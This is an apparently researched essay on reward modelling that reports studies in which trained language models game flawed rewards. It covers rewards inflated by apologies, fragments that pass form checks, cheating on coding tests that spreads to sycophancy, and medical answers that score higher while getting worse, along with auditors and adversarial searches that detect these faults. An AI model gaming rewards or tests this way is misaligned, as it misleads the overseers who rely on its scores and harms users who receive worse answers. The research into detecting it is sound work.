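Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much we should learn from a test run that finds no violations. Suppose the violation rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. A run of 520 tests comes out clean 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a clean run cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. Cutting those odds to a tenth of their starting value takes about 4,600 clean tests. Each clean test is much more informative when faults are common, so about 460 are enough for the same reduction if the choice is between 1% and 0.5%.

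### Why training finds what sampling misses

All these bounds assume that later inputs resemble the test inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small test sets to predict rare failures across far more queries, but it also requires the test queries to be representative. Policy training breaks this assumption by making outputs that the reward model overrates more likely.

Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's responses contains a flaw that raises its reward by 2, and the other responses all have equal rewards. With β = 5, the policy formula multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e^10, about 22,000, so flawed responses make up 96% of the policy's output. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model learned to overrate apologies and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

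The developer therefore has to look for high-scoring errors before training finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to do so. For responses that the target model R₁ scores above the starting model's average, the adversary's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

where R₂ is a second reward model and λ is usually above 1. The adversary therefore looks for responses that R₁ likes and R₂ doesn't. It succeeded over 80% of the time against three leading reward models, which gave high scores to responses without punctuation or with random text in the middle.

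Weaker searches missed most of these faults. In a test that used a stronger reward model in place of human judgment, running ordinary training for three times the best number of steps produced a successful attack on 8% of new prompts. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded on 19%, and the adversary succeeded on every prompt. Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the adversary's successful attacks to the training data as rejected responses. After two rounds, the attack stopped working, and policy training could run three times as long before exploitation appeared.

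Faults can remain after the attack stops working. The adversary can only find faults that make the two reward models disagree, so it misses any they share, such as high rewards for flattery learned from the same annotators. For an axiom, the developer can reward the adversary directly for finding violations, such as two wordings of one answer that get very different rewards. This search can find violations that a fixed benchmark of rewordings misses because its designers didn't think of them.

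A search that finds nothing is good evidence that a model is sound only if it would have found something in a faulty one. Kaur calculates that if a search succeeds against 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, one failed search provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean random tests at the low rates above. A failed search provides no evidence if the search succeeds against 90% of both. Trying the search on a model with a planted fault and on one known to be sound would help to estimate these success rates.

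### When the judge is wrong

A reward can be monotone in a measured safety score without being monotone in safety. Suppose the policy adds a paragraph of warnings to response D, the least safe in the running example, and the judge raises D's safety score from 0.7 to 0.95. D is no safer, but a monotone reward can't fall and a strictly monotone one must rise, so a stricter axiom more reliably rewards the policy for fooling the judge.

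A reward can be scored without errors and still leave out most of what matters. *LIFT* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B with a program that checked whether an answer met the stated constraints, such as its use of quotation marks, but not whether it addressed the question. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. When asked for quotations nested three deep, the model produced numbers wrapped in quotation marks and received the maximum score.

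### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the same problem in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with its own rubric, usually of 20 to 30 criteria. A judge model marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted sum of these verdicts. With positive weights, that reward is monotone in every verdict by construction.

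The researchers then scored answers to HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in two ways. Rubric coverage uses detailed criteria for each question, like those used in training. The other score uses criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters in response to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

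Physicians wrote these criteria but didn't grade the answers, so the result depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians nearly as well as they agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's measure), though it does worse on complex responses. Two other judges also recorded a fall:

| Score on physicians' criteria | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
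| Untrained model | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 20.3 | 75.9 |

The fall was smallest under Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the judge used in training. The share of the physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite marked as met but DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterwards. An audit that reuses the training judge, or uses a model from the same family, can therefore miss much of the damage.

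The researchers blame the weighted sum, which gives the same reward for a reminder to drink water as for an equally weighted decision about emergency care. Their alternative sorts the criteria into two to five groups and adds a group's weight to the reward only if every criterion in it is met. Suppose a group holds three of 30 equally weighted criteria. Under the sum, meeting one of them always adds 1/30 to the reward. Under grouping, it adds 3/30 if the other two are met and nothing otherwise. Both rewards are monotone in the verdicts, so both satisfy the axiom, even though one did more damage than the other.

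Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall score recovered 38%, as did rewriting each group with a clause stating what would make it fail. All three results were still well below the untrained model's. Cutting answer length by 42% (27.1) and giving critical criteria more weight (25.3) hardly helped.

The criteria were also part of the problem. The researchers kept the weighted sum but added one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The score rose to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. They set this result aside because the new criterion is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria check, but it suggests that a missing requirement can matter as much as the formula that combines the others. Adding the same criterion to the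 rewritten groups gave a score of 43.1.

A developer could have seen part of the problem before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
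| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice changed the reward less than a harmless paraphrase did. This kind of test takes few resources and works on any reward that can score edited text.

The damage also came early. In a repeat run, the physicians' score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that real quality can start to fall while the reward is still rising, so a developer can't use the reward curve to decide when to stop. The developer needs a separate measure of quality that is kept out of training and checked at every saved version of the policy.

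### From reward ranking to policy probability

Even with a perfect judge and a correct ranking, a low starting probability can leave the better response less likely than the worse one. With starting probabilities of 0.01 for the better response and 0.2 for the worse one, a reward advantage of 1 and β = 1, the policy formula gives

π(better) / π(worse) = (0.01 / 0.2) · e^1 ≈ 0.14

The better response would need a reward advantage of log 20, or about 3, to catch up. An audit that checks the ranking of pairs can't detect this problem, because the ranking is correct.

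A monotone reward can make the policy less safe on average. In the running example, adding safety and helpfulness with equal weight gives a reward that is monotone in both. If the starting model produces A and B half the time each, average safety is 0.85. With β = 5, B's share rises to 88% and average safety falls to 0.81. This doesn't violate the axiom, because B is more helpful than A. A developer who wants the policy to become safer has to measure the policy's safety or constrain it directly.

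### Whether constraints reduce exploitation or move it

A constraint on the reward closes off some ways of earning a high score without merit, and the policy may turn to others. The policy formula suggests that both effects are likely. Suppose the starting model gives sound answers 98% of the time and uses each of two exploits 1% of the time. Sound answers have a reward of 0, the first exploit 1.5 and the second 1. With β = 5, a constraint that removes the first exploit's advantage has this effect:

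| | Sound answers | First exploit | Second exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the constraint | 5% | 88% | 7% |
| After the constraint | 40% | 0.4% | 60% |

Total exploitation falls from 95% to 60%, but the second exploit becomes more than eight times as common. If the constraint leaves all other rewards unchanged, total exploitation must fall in this model. Harm can still grow if the second exploit is much worse than the first.

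The best evidence that exploitation moves elsewhere when constrained comes from a length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested. The penalty shortened answers but made the model more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training without it changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that exploits can also spread without any constraint. A model trained only to cheat on coding tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, and the spread sped up after cheating on code had levelled off.

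Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction worked. Suppose a reward adds up length, confidence and real quality, and the developer removes length. In their example, where the three features are normally distributed among the starting model's responses, the average quality of the trained policy changes by

−β · (covariance of length and quality)

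If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length lowers quality. This covariance between length and quality depends on the starting model, so a correction with identical test results can help one policy and harm another. They recommend training on the corrected reward from at least two starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it to another feature. Their standard is strict, however, because it counts any change in another unwanted feature as a move. In the proof's example of a harmful move, the other unwanted feature becomes weaker, and the harm comes entirely from lower quality.

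Other experiments show large reductions. Beigi and colleagues trained an auditor to recognise exploitative responses from the reward model's internal activations, then multiplied each reward by the auditor's confidence that the response was genuine. For Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training had raised the rate of sycophancy from 34% to 68%, and with the auditor it was 36%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Cheating on code fell from 57% to 18%. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped against others. (The multiplication makes sense only for positive rewards, since a negative reward rises when multiplied by a small number.)

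*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that closing loopholes in the test environment cut the exploit rate by 88%, or 5.7 percentage points, without making agents less accurate. But the benchmark tests agents that have already been trained, so they had no chance to find the remaining loopholes during training.

Limiting how far the policy moves is a less selective remedy. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger KL penalty suppressed cheating on coding tasks, but accuracy ended up only within 3 points of the untrained model's. A different regulariser nearly eliminated cheating and kept most of the accuracy gain from training.

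In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect trouble from very capable systems, using an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires the reward to carry an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A few short axioms would carry far too little, since a message of k bits can convey at most k bits of information. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results. The argument assumes near-perfect optimisation, and a chatbot held close to its starting model by a KL penalty is far from that.

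None of this tests the axioms themselves. The medical study trained a policy on a monotone reward but did not compare it with a non-monotone one. A direct test would fit two reward models to the same labels, with one provably monotone in chosen features, then train a policy on each and measure how much each policy exploits those features and the remaining inputs. No published experiment seems to have done this. Until one does, developers should expect a constraint to remove the exploits it rules out, and should monitor the inputs it leaves unconstrained.

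### Symptoms and likely faults

| Symptom | Fault it points to |
|---|---|
| A reward built to be monotone falls when a chosen score rises | A programming error, or another input that changed at the same time |
| Random tests are clean, but the trained policy is full of high-scoring errors | Tests drawn from the starting model's responses, with no deliberate search |
| Deleting the key advice barely changes the reward | A missing criterion, or a sum in which easy criteria make up for it |
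| The reward rises while scores on held-out criteria fall | Criteria that cover too little, or a formula that combines them badly |
| The training judge and an unrelated judge disagree more and more | A policy that has learned to please the training judge |
| Answers shrink to fragments that pass every check | A reward that checks form and ignores content |
| One phrase, such as an apology, spreads through the answers | A feature that the reward model overrates |
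| Answers get shorter, but also more confident and less accurate | Exploitation that has moved to an unconstrained feature |
| Short wrong answers beat long correct ones | A length correction that went too far |
| Exploitation disappears along with the gains from training | A KL penalty so strong that the policy has stopped learning |
| The reward ranks a response first, but the policy rarely gives it | A low starting probability, or too small a β or reward gap |
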